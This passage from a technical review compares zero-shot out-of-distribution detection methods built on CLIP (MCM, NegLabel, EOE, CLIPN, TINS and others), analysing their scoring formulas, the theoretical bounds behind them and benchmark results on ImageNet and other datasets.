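A procedure called NegMining then selects the words that lie far from the ID names. It puts every candidate word $w$ and every ID name into a template and computes their text vectors. The distance between two texts is their negative cosine similarity. Each candidate has $K$ such distances, one per ID name, and NegMining takes their 5th percentile:

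$$d(w) = \text{percentile}_{5\%}\{-\cos(T(w), T(t_k)) : k = 1,\dots,K\}$$

It keeps the 10,000 candidates with the largest $d(w)$.

With 1,000 ID names, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest name. If the distance to the nearest name were used instead, a single odd ID name could determine whether a candidate is kept. The choice makes little difference on ImageNet-1k, where the average FPR95 was 25.40% with the 5th percentile, 26.81% with the nearest name and 25.63% with the median distance.

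NegMining looks for words that ID images won't match, but it can't check whether OOD images will match them. In the ten-name example, the one or two nearest ID names determine the 5th percentile, so "wolf" gets a small distance because it is close to "dog". NegMining keeps 10,000 of at least 50,000 WordNet candidates, so it may well discard "wolf". The remaining words would then behave like the unrelated words in the table, and NegLabel would accept the wolf image as ID. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes the same point about fine-grained OOD images, whose class names are unlikely to be selected because they are close to the names of related ID classes.

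The percentile rule can also keep words that it should remove. With the ImageNet names, a candidate has to be close to about 50 of them before its distance shrinks much. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so the rule will probably remove a word for another breed. But it can keep a word that is close to just one ID name, even if the word names a subtype of that class. This may help explain why *NegRefine* (2025) reports subcategories of ID classes among NegLabel's labels, which can cause NegLabel to reject ID images.

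The mined list also depends little on the ID names. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced the ImageNet names with those of other datasets, 89.5% to 93.0% of the selected words stayed the same, so NegLabel seems to use nearly the same general-purpose list for very different tasks.

#### The score and the groups

NegLabel uses the same summed score as Fort and colleagues, at a temperature of 0.01. Jiang and colleagues call this score sum-softmax and prefer it to the maximum because CLIP often confuses similar ID classes. For an ImageNet photo of a husky in a shark costume, CLIP gives the highest probability to "great white shark" and some to two dog breeds. No single name gets a high probability, but all three are ID names, so their sum is high.

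On the usual ImageNet tests, the sum is at best slightly better than the maximum. Without the grouping described next, its AUROC was slightly better (93.76% against 93.46%) but its FPR95 was slightly worse (28.19% against 27.48%).

NegLabel divides the 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups of 100. It computes a separate score for each group, using all the ID names every time, and averages the 100 scores:

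$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{g=1}^{100}\frac{A(x)}{A(x)+B_g(x)}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the sum of exponentials over the ID names, and $B_g(x)$ is the same sum over the labels in group $g$.

The labels are split into groups because a longer list makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose one of the 10,000 words has a similarity of 0.31 to the ordinary dog photo, while the rest are at 0.16. If all the labels compete together, that one word pulls the photo's score down to 0.018. With groups, it sharply lowers only one score in a hundred, and the average is 0.989. On ImageNet-1k, grouping reduced average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. Grouping made almost no difference when Jiang and colleagues picked the words at random.

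Averaging weakens useful matches in the same way. Suppose "wolf" does survive the mining as one of the 10,000 labels. The wolf photo scores 0.018 without groups, which makes it easy to reject, but 0.986 with groups, almost the same as the 0.987 for the dog in the unusual pose. An OOD image has to match labels in many groups before its score falls far. A photo of a forest probably does, since a dictionary has many words for what it shows, but a lookalike with only one suitable label probably doesn't. Grouping may therefore be a poor choice for near OOD even if it helps on the usual far-OOD tests.

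The wording of the template has a larger effect than the grouping. Jiang and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 25.40% with their template, "The nice ...", and 36.78% with "A photo of a ...". They suggest that too many neutral words make the text encoder produce similar embeddings for the negative labels and the ID names.

NegLabel's main result uses the template, percentile and number of labels that each had the best average FPR95 of the options Jiang and colleagues tried. They compared the options on the same four far-OOD sets, which a user wouldn't have. But they kept these settings for other CLIP-like models, and NegLabel also worked reasonably well with those, so the settings aren't tied to a single model.

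### Names suggested by a language model

For EOE, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave GPT-3.5 three different instructions:

- For far OOD, the model first sorts the ID names into broad categories. It then lists things that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them.
- For near OOD, the model goes through the ID names one at a time and suggests things that look similar but belong to a different group.
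- For fine-grained OOD, where every image shows the same kind of thing, such as a bird, the model lists species that are missing from the user's list.

They asked for 500 names on the smaller far-OOD tasks and the fine-grained ones, and three per ID name for near OOD.

The near-OOD instruction might well miss the wolf, since it is limited to lookalikes from outside the ID class's group, and wolves are close relatives of dogs. The fine-grained instruction suits this case better, but the user would have to know to expect such images. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among the three instructions requires some knowledge of the task. When they used the far-OOD instruction for everything, EOE still beat MCM in most cases.

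Asking for visually similar categories seems to matter. With ten ImageNet classes as the ID set, asking for arbitrary or visually dissimilar categories gave worse results. The suggested names don't have to be correct guesses, because a wrong name can work if the thing it names looks more like the OOD image than the ID classes do. For the same ten classes, the language model suggested "submarine", and photos of steam locomotives matched that label better than any other.

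EOE's score takes the best ID name's share of the softmax and subtracts a fraction of the best OOD prompt's share:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \frac{\max_{i} \exp(s_i(x)) - \beta \max_{j} \exp(\tilde{s}_j(x))}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i(x)) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{s}_j(x))}$$

Cao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. The temperature is 1, but the subtracted term uses the maximum, so a single good match isn't averaged away. In the ten-name example with "wolf" added, the ordinary dog scores 0.0743, the dog in the unusual pose 0.0731 and the wolf 0.0715, which is the right order. With $\beta$ at zero, the wolf would score slightly above the dog in the unusual pose, so just adding "wolf" to MCM's denominator isn't enough here.

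A language model can also suggest names that are too close to the ID classes. EOE removes exact duplicates of the ID names. For one ID set of 20 ImageNet classes, Cao and colleagues also removed suggestions whose cosine similarity to an ID name was above 85%, to avoid rejecting too many ID images.

EOE also depends on the language model's knowledge of the ID classes. Cao and colleagues suggest prompting the model first to check for this knowledge and falling back on MCM if it is missing. EOE doesn't seem to need a particularly strong model for everyday classes. On the ten ImageNet classes, the small LLaMA2-7B gave a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5.

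### Negated class names

Fort and colleagues tried negating the known names, which avoids having to guess the unknown ones. They added a copy of each ID name with "the opposite of" in front. AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and 71.89% with CIFAR-10, both better than chance but worse than using the ID names alone.

The likely reason is that CLIP mostly ignores negation. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared photos of dogs with ordinary and negated texts about dogs and cats. The similarities for all four kinds of text overlapped heavily, so CLIP didn't reliably give a dog photo a lower score with "not having a dog" than with a true description.

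CLIPN adds a "no" text encoder to CLIP. The new encoder starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and is trained while the original text encoder and the image encoder stay fixed. The training data is CC-3M, a set of about three million captioned images from the web. For each caption, CLIPN makes a negated version using a phrase such as "a photo without". In the version that generally works best, 16 learned vectors replace the negative wording.

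For image $i$ and caption $j$, let $f_i$ be the image vector, $g_j$ the vector of the ordinary caption and $g_j^{\text{no}}$ that of the negated one. CLIPN compares the two texts in a softmax of their own:

$$p_{ij}^{\text{no}} = \frac{\exp(f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau)}{\exp(f_i\cdot g_j/\tau)+\exp(f_i\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau)}$$

One part of the training pushes this probability towards 0 when the caption belongs to the image and towards 1 when it belongs to another image. This treats every other image's caption as false, which will sometimes be wrong, since two photos in the same batch can both show a dog. A second part pushes each caption's vector away from the vector of its negated version.

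After training, CLIPN needs only the ID names and their negated versions. Wang and colleagues propose two ways to decide. "Competing-to-win" finds the best ID name and rejects the image if the "no" probability for that name is above one half. "Agreeing-to-differ" takes all the ID names into account. It multiplies each name's softmax share $p_j$ by $1-p_j^{\text{no}}$ and gives whatever is left over to an unknown class:

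$$p_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K}(1-p_j^{\text{no}})\,p_j$$

In the ten-name example, "dog" has a softmax share of 0.997 for the wolf photo at a temperature of 0.01. Suppose the "no" probability for "dog" is 0.8. Competing-to-win then rejects the wolf. Agreeing-to-differ gives the unknown class a probability of about 0.80. The formula in the paper compares this with the original ID shares, so it would accept the wolf, because 0.80 is below 0.997. However, the accompanying description includes shrinking the ID probabilities. Comparing 0.80 with the shrunken share of "dog", about 0.20, would reject the wolf, which seems more sensible.

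Neither rule needs a threshold, which is useful when there are no ID images to set one with. Wang and colleagues compute AUROC and FPR95 from the continuous scores that the rules are based on. Whether CLIPN rejects an image of a wolf depends on whether the "no" encoder learned to tell wolves from dogs from its training captions.

### Costs and assumptions

| Method | Extra training | Other costs | Main assumption |
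|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | None | A few more text vectors | The user knows the outside classes |
| ZOC | A caption decoder, trained on MS-COCO | New words and text vectors for every image | The decoder finds words for unknown things and avoids synonyms of the ID names |
| NegLabel | None | A few minutes of mining on one graphics card, then about 1 millisecond per image | The dictionary has words that OOD images match and ID images don't |
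| EOE | None | Language-model queries for each new list of ID names | The language model knows the ID classes, and the user knows roughly what kind of OOD images to expect |
| CLIPN | A second text encoder, trained on CC-3M | A second set of text vectors | What the encoder learns about "no" applies to the user's classes |

MCM, NegLabel, EOE and the score that Fort and colleagues used are all post-hoc scores. A comparison of "post-hoc methods" with "negative-label methods" would therefore put NegLabel on both sides. NegLabel differs from MCM because it adds text labels from outside the known classes.

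A dictionary may also contain the exact names of a test's OOD classes. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the dictionary is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP on subjects it saw in training. They also say that developers who know some likely OOD classes can add those names by hand. The argument is reasonable, since any user can search the same dictionary. But the OOD classes in a benchmark have names, often ordinary dictionary words such as "forest" or "iceberg", while a manufacturing defect or an unfamiliar growth on a medical scan may not.

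## What the theory explains about the gap

ID-only scores trail methods that add outside labels mainly because they can't separate two images with the same similarities to the known class names. This explanation needs no theorem, and the published proofs address narrower questions. Ming and colleagues' theorem concerns when the softmax improves a score built from the known names. Another argument shows how thousands of added labels could separate ID from OOD images. Three papers from 2026 examine how CLIP arranges images and texts and how detectors choose the added words.

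### When the softmax helps

Ming and colleagues prove that MCM does at least as well as the raw maximum similarity under two conditions. The first concerns OOD images. Take any OOD image, set aside its best-matching ID name $\hat{y}$, and let $s_{(2)}$ be the highest similarity among the other $K-1$ names. This runner-up must exceed the average of those $K-1$ similarities by less than a fixed amount $\delta$:

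$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat{y}}\left(s_{(2)}(x)-s_i(x)\right)<\delta$$

The assumption means that an OOD image is about equally similar to all the names except the best match, which can stand out by any amount. The wolf in the ten-name example satisfies this exactly, since its similarities to the nine names other than "dog" are all equal. A photo of an unlisted dog breed might not satisfy it if the list includes several similar breeds.

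The second condition is a minimum temperature. Let $\lambda$ be MCM's threshold and $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ the threshold for the raw maximum. MCM's false positive rate is no higher than the raw maximum's if the temperature is above

$$T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\left(\lambda_{\text{raw}}+\delta-s_{(2)}\right)}{K\lambda-1}$$

The proof starts from an OOD image that MCM accepts, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{s_i-s_{\max}}{\tau}\right)<\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

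Because $e^u$ is at least $1+u$, the best name's leads over all the others must add up to more than $(K-1/\lambda)\tau$. The assumption limits how much of that total can come from names far below the runner-up, so the rest must come from a high $s_{\max}$. When $\tau$ is above $T$, $s_{\max}$ must be above $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, so the raw score accepts every OOD image that MCM accepts, and possibly others.

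Ming and colleagues checked the bound with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist's plant photos as OOD. They read approximate values off their plots: 0.011 for $\lambda$, 0.26 for $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, 0.03 for $\delta$ and 0.23 for the runner-up. This gives

$$T=\frac{0.011\times 99\times 0.06}{100\times 0.011-1}=\frac{0.0653}{0.1}\approx 0.65$$

They ran MCM at a temperature of 1, which is above 0.65, and concluded that the softmax provably helps in this case. They also measured the effect, and the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points.

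The measured improvement is solid, but the check of the bound is sensitive to small changes in its inputs because its denominator is the difference between two similar numbers. If the threshold were 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, the denominator would be 0.05 and the bound would be about 1.25, above the temperature used. The calculation also uses one runner-up similarity for all OOD images, but an image with a runner-up similarity of 0.19 would need a temperature above 1.09.

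Raising the temperature doesn't fix this, because the detector has to reset $\lambda$ to keep accepting 95% of ID images. At a temperature of 10, the threshold for the same ID images would be near 0.0101, and the bound would rise to about 6. Under the approximation used earlier for MCM, the condition becomes that the lead over the average required by MCM, about 0.1 here, must exceed $\lambda_{\text{raw}}+\delta-s_{(2)}$, which is 0.06. Temperature hardly affects this comparison.

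The conditions can't both hold for Oxford Pets, where the raw maximum had a lower error than MCM. A likely reason is that far-OOD photos there have low runner-up similarities, which makes the bound high.

Both scores in the theorem use only the ID names. The theorem helps explain why MCM beats the raw maximum on ImageNet, but it doesn't show whether adding labels would do better still.

### Added labels as noisy votes

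Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why negative labels help. A negative label matches an image if their similarity passes some cutoff, and each match counts as evidence that the image is OOD. Suppose a label matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$. If $M$ labels match independently, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$, where $p$ is $p_1$ for ID images and $p_2$ for OOD images. The distance between the ID and OOD means grows in proportion to $M$, while the spread grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, so the separation relative to the spread grows with $\sqrt{M}$.

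The table uses invented match rates of 1% for ID images and 2% for OOD images. The ranges extend one standard deviation on either side of the mean.

| Labels | Votes for an ID image | Votes for an OOD image | Distance between means, in OOD standard deviations | FPR95, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ± 1.0 | 2 ± 1.4 | 0.7 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100 ± 9.9 | 200 ± 14 | 7.1 | about one in a billion |

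Jiang and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one, which they note requires an expected count of at least 5. With 100 labels the expected counts are only 1 and 2, so the 68% isn't reliable. The exact binomial calculation gives 76% if the detector breaks ties at random. In this model, 100 labels help a little, and 10,000 make detection almost perfect.

NegLabel's actual FPR95 on ImageNet-1k, with 10,000 labels, is 25.40%. The assumption of independence probably accounts for much of the difference, since a photo that matches "woodland" tends to match "grove" too. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of votes would make the variance with 10,000 labels about 101 times larger than under independence. Those labels would then separate the images about as well as 99 independent ones, and adding more labels could never do better than 100 independent ones.

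A correlation that small could arise just because OOD images differ from one another. It would appear, for example, if their match rates averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. An OOD image with a match rate of 1% would look like an ID image no matter how many labels were used.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a more general version in which each label has its own match probability. This version doesn't assume that all labels are equally useful, but it still treats the votes as independent. They acknowledge that the gains can't continue forever, because later labels overlap with earlier ones or distinguish the images less well.

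The model also requires the match rate $p_1$ to be lower than the match rate $p_2$. Jiang and colleagues rely on NegMining for this, but it uses no images. If $p_1$ were higher than $p_2$, adding labels would make detection worse.

Even labels that match ID and OOD images equally often can make detection worse. Suppose a detector adds 40,000 such labels, each with a match rate of 2%, to the 10,000 useful ones in the table. The means stay 100 votes apart, but the spread more than doubles, and FPR95 rises from almost zero to about 5%. This is consistent with NegLabel's results, which got worse when the list grew from 10,000 to 50,000 words.

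The binomial argument counts each label as a vote, but NegLabel weights labels by their similarity to the image. At its temperature of 0.01, a label with a similarity 0.05 higher than another's counts about 148 times as much, so a few close matches can outweigh thousands of weak ones. The ID names also affect the score. The binomial argument explains well how weak clues could add up to a strong one, but it can't predict how much NegLabel gains from a given list of labels.

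### Images that the known names cannot separate

Suppose a photo of a dog and a photo of a wolf both have a similarity of 0.26 to "dog" and 0.18 to each of the other nine ID names. An ID-only score uses only those ten numbers, so it must give both photos the same value, whatever its formula or temperature. If the similarity to "wolf" is 0.23 for the dog and 0.30 for the wolf, a score that also uses this label can separate them. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that the ID names may not capture the differences between ID and OOD images.

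When the list of class names is short, two different images can easily get the same scores. CLIP-B/16's vectors have 512 entries, and ten names cover at most ten directions in that space. Two image vectors can differ in the other 502 directions and still have identical similarities to all ten names.

The argument needs some modification for the 1,000 ImageNet names, because their text vectors may span all 512 dimensions. If they do, the 1,000 similarities determine the image's vector, and the image's similarity to "wolf" is a weighted sum of its similarities to the ID names. But calculating the weights requires the text vector for "wolf", and a score that uses that vector has added an OOD prompt.

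MCM also discards most of the information in the 1,000 similarities, since two images with the same highest similarity and the same average get nearly the same score. A better ID-only score could use more of the pattern, but it would still lack information about which patterns belong to unknown classes. Added words provide a guess at that information.

The missing information matters little when the ID names alone already separate the OOD images clearly from the ID images. On Stanford Cars, MCM makes almost no errors on far OOD, so adding labels can barely improve the result. Longer lists of ID names leave much more room for improvement. Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 for MCM of 32.58% with 100 ImageNet classes and 2.60% with 20. They chose the 20 classes deliberately and the 100 at random, so the two lists differ in more than length.

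Near-OOD images, such as the wolf, can be hard to detect even with a short list. Added labels help only if they distinguish those images from ID ones.

### The gap between image and text vectors

Jiang and colleagues report that matching images and texts in CLIP have a cosine similarity of around 0.3, and mismatched pairs around 0.1. These values correspond to angles of about 73 and 84 degrees, so even a matching image and text point in very different directions. Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, a separation called the modality gap.

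The gap hurts detection when it shifts the text vectors of some class names more than others. If it shifted every text vector by the same amount, all of an image's similarities would change equally, and the softmax would cancel the change.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that the text vector of a class name is generally a poor substitute for the best vector for that class. They define the best vector, or prototype, as the one a user with labelled images would get by training one vector per class to classify them. They prove in their first theorem that this prototype is a weighted sum of image vectors, rescaled to length 1, in which images of the class have positive weights and other images have negative weights.

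Such a sum always stays within the span of the image vectors, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. A text vector may have a component outside it. If the part inside the span has length $q$, the second theorem shows that the squared distance between the text vector and the best prototype is at least

$$2(1-q)$$

With $q=0.9$ the minimum is 0.2. With $q=1$ it is zero, and the theorem then guarantees no gap at all.

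Hu and colleagues don't measure this minimum for CLIP, and it may well be zero on ImageNet. Any 512 linearly independent image vectors span CLIP-B/16's space, and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. The bound would be above zero only if all the image vectors were orthogonal to the same direction.

The bound also measures a component that has little effect on detection. The part of a text vector outside the span is at right angles to every image vector inside the span, so it adds nothing to their similarities. Because the text vector has a fixed length, this part only shortens the part inside the span, which scales down all of that class's similarities by the same factor. The theorem proves that text vectors can differ from the best prototypes, but not that this difference raises the false positive rate.

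The experimental evidence is more informative. Hu and colleagues start with the ID text vectors as prototypes and adjust them as test images arrive. When an image's softmax maximum is high enough, the method treats the image as ID and moves the prototypes to fit CLIP's predictions for it. Without OOD prompts, the method's average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 30.48%, against 43.93% for MCM in the same comparison. That closes most of the gap between MCM and NegLabel, which has an FPR95 of 25.40%.

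However, applying the same idea to NegLabel, with adjusted prototypes for both ID and negative labels, lowered its FPR95 to 12.79%. The difference between the two families was 18.5 points before the adjustments and 17.7 after. Better prototypes seem to help both families about equally, so the modality gap probably isn't the main reason ID-only scores do worse. The adjusted versions also learn from unlabelled test images, some of which show ID classes, so they aren't zero-shot in the sense used here.

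Hu and colleagues also give a convergence theorem for these updates. It limits how far their total loss, measured against CLIP's own predictions, can exceed that of the best fixed prototypes. The proof has a gap because it assumes that rescaling two vectors to length 1 never moves them further apart, but two points close to the centre of a sphere can end up on opposite sides of it. Even a complete proof would concern how well the prototypes fit CLIP's predictions, which can be wrong.

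### Why distances between texts can mislead

CLIP's training compares images with texts and never directly compares two texts, but NegMining compares texts to pick words that are far from the ID names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that a word can be far from every ID name and still match ID images. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photo of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". In other cases, no single negative label matched better than the correct name, but many weaker matches together took a larger share of the softmax than the correct name did.

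Basic geometry allows very large mismatches. If a photo has a similarity of 0.3 to the text vector for "dog", and another word's vector has a similarity of 0.5 to that same vector, the photo's similarity to the other word could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98. Similarities in a trained model vary much less than this, but CLIP's similarities for good and bad matches differ by only about 0.2, so a small discrepancy can cause an error.

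Xu and colleagues instead compare each candidate word with images. For each class, they average the vectors of 16 ID images and measure the distance from that average to the class name. A word qualifies only if it is further from every class's average than that class's name is. They keep the qualifying words that exceed the class-name distances by the most, summed across all classes.

Replacing NegLabel's words with these reduced average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 25.40% to 24.12%. The number of words may also have changed, because 25.40% is NegLabel's published result with 10,000 words, and Xu and colleagues generally use 2,000. Their selection rule isn't zero-shot because it needs ID images (16,000 for ImageNet-1k), although it doesn't train on them.

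The kind of distance mattered more in another part of their method. When a test image looks clearly OOD, the method searches for a text vector that closely matches it, to use as a candidate negative label. With NegLabel's original words kept, FPR95 was 20.84% when they filtered the candidates by distances between texts and 14.76% when they used distances between texts and images. These results support their account, but they come from particular test sets and don't show that text distances must fail.

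### Correcting for words that describe known classes

A mined list may contain words that actually describe ID classes. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, try to correct for these words without identifying them. They treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the words are related to some ID class and the rest are true negatives. If $Q$ is the distribution of all the words, $P^+$ that of the related ones and $P^-$ that of the true negatives, then

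$$P^-=\frac{Q-\alpha P^+}{1-\alpha}$$

The same subtraction works for averages. Suppose half the words in the dictionary are related to ID classes, and for one photo the softmax exponentials average 5 over the whole dictionary and 8 over the related words. The other half, the true negatives, must then average 2, because half of 8 plus half of 2 is 5. The detector can use this average in its score without knowing which words are the true negatives.

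Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal score, which draws only on true negatives, approaches a simple formula as the number of negative labels grows. They then limit the expected error from estimating its averages with $m$ dictionary words and $n$ related words. The error in the logarithm of the score is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\pi e^{3\kappa}}{2m}}+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\pi e^{3\kappa}}{2n}}$$

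Here $\kappa$ is the number that multiplies the similarities, or one divided by the temperature. The limit shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, but at the usual temperature of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 100 and the factor $e^{1.5\kappa}$ is about $10^{65}$. No dictionary is large enough to make such a limit useful. (Peng and colleagues list $\kappa$ as 0.01, apparently meaning the number they divide by. Multiplying by 0.01 would make all the exponentials nearly equal.)

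The method as tested also departs from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires random samples, but the method uses 12,000 dictionary words from the densest parts of the text space. For related words, it uses the ID names' own vectors with a little noise added. It also requires a guess for $\alpha$, which was set to 0.5.

The subtraction can push the estimate for the true negatives below zero, which is impossible because exponentials are always positive. If the related words in the example averaged 12 instead of 8, the estimate would be −2. This is most likely for an image that matches an ID name strongly. The proof relies on the estimate being positive, but the formula as written doesn't guarantee that.

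On ImageNet-1k, the method reduced NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.40% to 22.37%. Peng and colleagues changed both the choice of words and the score, so the correction may account for only part of the three-point reduction. Their theory assumes that negative labels help and concerns how to improve the list, so it doesn't explain the much larger difference between NegLabel and MCM.

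## Direct comparisons on shared test sets

In an early comparison from 2022, Ming and colleagues tested MCM, which uses only the ID class names, against their own version of ZOC, which generates candidate labels from each image. With 20 ImageNet classes as the ID set, MCM did better on all four far-OOD sets. ZOC's original decoder was trained on MS-COCO, whose captions miss many ImageNet classes, so they replaced it with ClipCap, a caption generator trained on a much larger collection. They extracted the nouns from each caption with a parser and removed those that overlapped with the ID names.

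MCM's average AUROC in this setting is 99.32%, so added labels could have raised it by at most 0.68 points. The baseline may also have run at a poor temperature, because Ming and colleagues used 1 unless they said otherwise, and the summed score needs a much lower value. The result is stronger evidence against labels taken from captions than against added labels in general. The version of ZOC that Jiang and colleagues later built for ImageNet-1k also did badly, with an average FPR95 of 85.19%.

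### From MCM to NegLabel on ImageNet-1k

By 2024 the order had reversed. The table shows results for ImageNet-1k with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The first four columns of figures give FPR95 on each OOD set. The EOE row comes from a later comparison by Xu and colleagues, and each of the other rows comes from the paper that introduced the method.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
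|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| CLIPN | 23.94% | 26.17% | 33.45% | 40.83% | 31.10% | 93.10% |
| EOE | 12.29% | 20.40% | 30.16% | 57.53% | 30.09% | 92.96% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% | 94.21% |

NegLabel's lead over MCM is 29 points on iNaturalist but only 9 on Places. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, and WordNet lists many obscure ones, such as the fern genus "Amauropelta", so NegLabel probably has unusually good labels for it. Without iNaturalist, NegLabel's average lead over MCM falls from 17 points to 13, and its lead over CLIPN almost disappears (33.2% against 33.5%).

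NegLabel's lead over MCM also depends on the wording of the prompt template. With a template close to MCM's, NegLabel averaged 36.78%, only six points better than MCM. MCM might also improve with a different template, so neither difference measures the effect of the added labels alone.

CLIPN's figure is even harder to compare with MCM's. Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images, but took MCM's results from the original paper, which used OpenAI's model. With the LAION model, MaxLogit had an average FPR95 of 52.49% in their tests, against 69.08% with OpenAI's model. That difference is larger than CLIPN's 12-point lead over MCM, although different prompts may explain part of it. But MCM could do worse on the LAION model, since the softmax maximum had an FPR95 of 76.22% there. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) wanted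 to include CLIPN in their comparison in *COOkeD* but couldn't reproduce its published results.

NegLabel also beat MCM on some smaller tests with closely related classes. With 20 ImageNet classes as the ID set and 10 related ones as OOD, Jiang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 4.60% for NegLabel and 13.04% for MCM. When they swapped the two sets, the figures were 5.10% and 6.00%. With 100 ID classes and the same 10 OOD classes, NegLabel's FPR95 was 40.20% and MCM's was 60.00%.

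The gap can widen further when the ID images look unusual. Peng and colleagues kept the four OOD sets but replaced the ImageNet photos with other pictures of ImageNet classes. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection of ordinary photos, MCM had an FPR95 of 55.61% and NegLabel 29.77%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, MCM had 76.72% and NegLabel 20.63%. Jiang and colleagues attribute NegLabel's advantage to its summed score, which is less affected than MCM when CLIP confuses one ID class with another.

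### Later methods and the information they use

The best results since then mostly come from methods that use more than class names and outside text. *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that adapt to the test images separately from those that don't. The table follows that division and shows which methods use ID images.

| Method | ID images | Learns from test images | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
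|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | None | No | 25.40% | 94.21% |
| Debiased mining (Peng and colleagues) | None | No | 22.37% | 94.52% |
| CSP | None | No | 17.51% | 95.76% |
| AdaNeg | None | Yes | 18.92% | 96.66% |
| InterNeg (Xu and colleagues) | 16 per class | Yes | 14.04% | 97.43% |
| TINS | 16 per class | Yes | 6.72% | 98.51% |

CSP, a 2024 method that extends NegLabel's vocabulary, has the best result in the table among the strictly zero-shot methods. Peng and colleagues call their 2026 result state of the art, but their results table omits CSP even though they cite it.

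Xu and colleagues list InterNeg as zero-shot because it doesn't train on ID data, although it uses ID images to choose its words. But most of its improvement comes from the test images, since the chosen words alone lowered FPR95 only to 24.12%.

TINS creates new OOD prompts while it runs. When an image gets a low score, the method treats it as probably OOD and looks for a text vector that describes it. It freezes CLIP and adjusts an invented word in the prompt "a photo of ..." for 30 steps. If $v$ is the image's vector, $t$ the prompt's text vector and $\mu_c$ the average vector of the 16 reference images for class $c$, it minimises

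$$1-\cos(t,v)+\frac{0.3}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(1+\cos(t,\mu_c)\right)$$

The first part pulls the text towards the image, and the sum pushes the text away from the ID classes. The sum matters because some low-scoring images are in fact ID, and a prompt that describes one of them would make the detector reject similar ID images later.

Adding prompts from test images doesn't necessarily help. A version of TINS without the sum or NegLabel-style groups had an FPR95 of 44.32%, slightly worse than MCM. One reason is that each new prompt enlarges the softmax denominator, which lowers the scores of later images. Grouping the prompts lowered FPR95 to 24.00%, shuffling them before grouping lowered it to 9.87%, and adding the sum lowered it to 6.68%.

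These tests also make adaptation fairly easy, because the OOD images in each one come from a single collection. When Yang and colleagues presented the four OOD sets one after another without resetting TINS's learned prompts, its average FPR95 rose from 6.72% to 9.60%. That is still far below NegLabel's FPR95, so TINS doesn't depend entirely on seeing OOD images from only one collection.

### Results beyond ImageNet

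Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared MCM and NegLabel on five ID datasets, using the same CLIP models for both. They mainly wanted to test an ensemble that combines CLIP with classifiers trained on ID images, but the comparison is also useful for zero-shot methods.

Three of the ID datasets are common choices: ImageNet-1k, a 200-class subset of it, and CIFAR-100. The other two are PatternNet, a set of satellite images of 38 kinds of land use and landmark, and Textures, which most other studies use only as OOD. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used about half the classes in each of these two as ID and the rest as near OOD, so the near-OOD images come from the same source as the ID images and differ mainly in subject.

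For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The satellite and texture tests use a similar mixture for far OOD. The table gives AUROC with ViT-B/16, and the average gives near and far OOD equal weight.

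| ID dataset | Near, MCM | Near, NegLabel | Far, MCM | Far, NegLabel | Average, MCM | Average, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68.90% | 73.15% | 91.33% | 94.65% | 80.12% | 83.90% |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.60% | 86.08% | 96.90% | 97.96% | 90.75% | 92.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.63% | 70.10% | 79.10% | 66.77% | 76.37% | 68.44% |
| Satellite images | 71.85% | 65.85% | 86.81% | 98.49% | 79.33% | 82.17% |
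| Textures | 61.84% | 55.03% | 86.91% | 90.67% | 74.37% | 72.85% |

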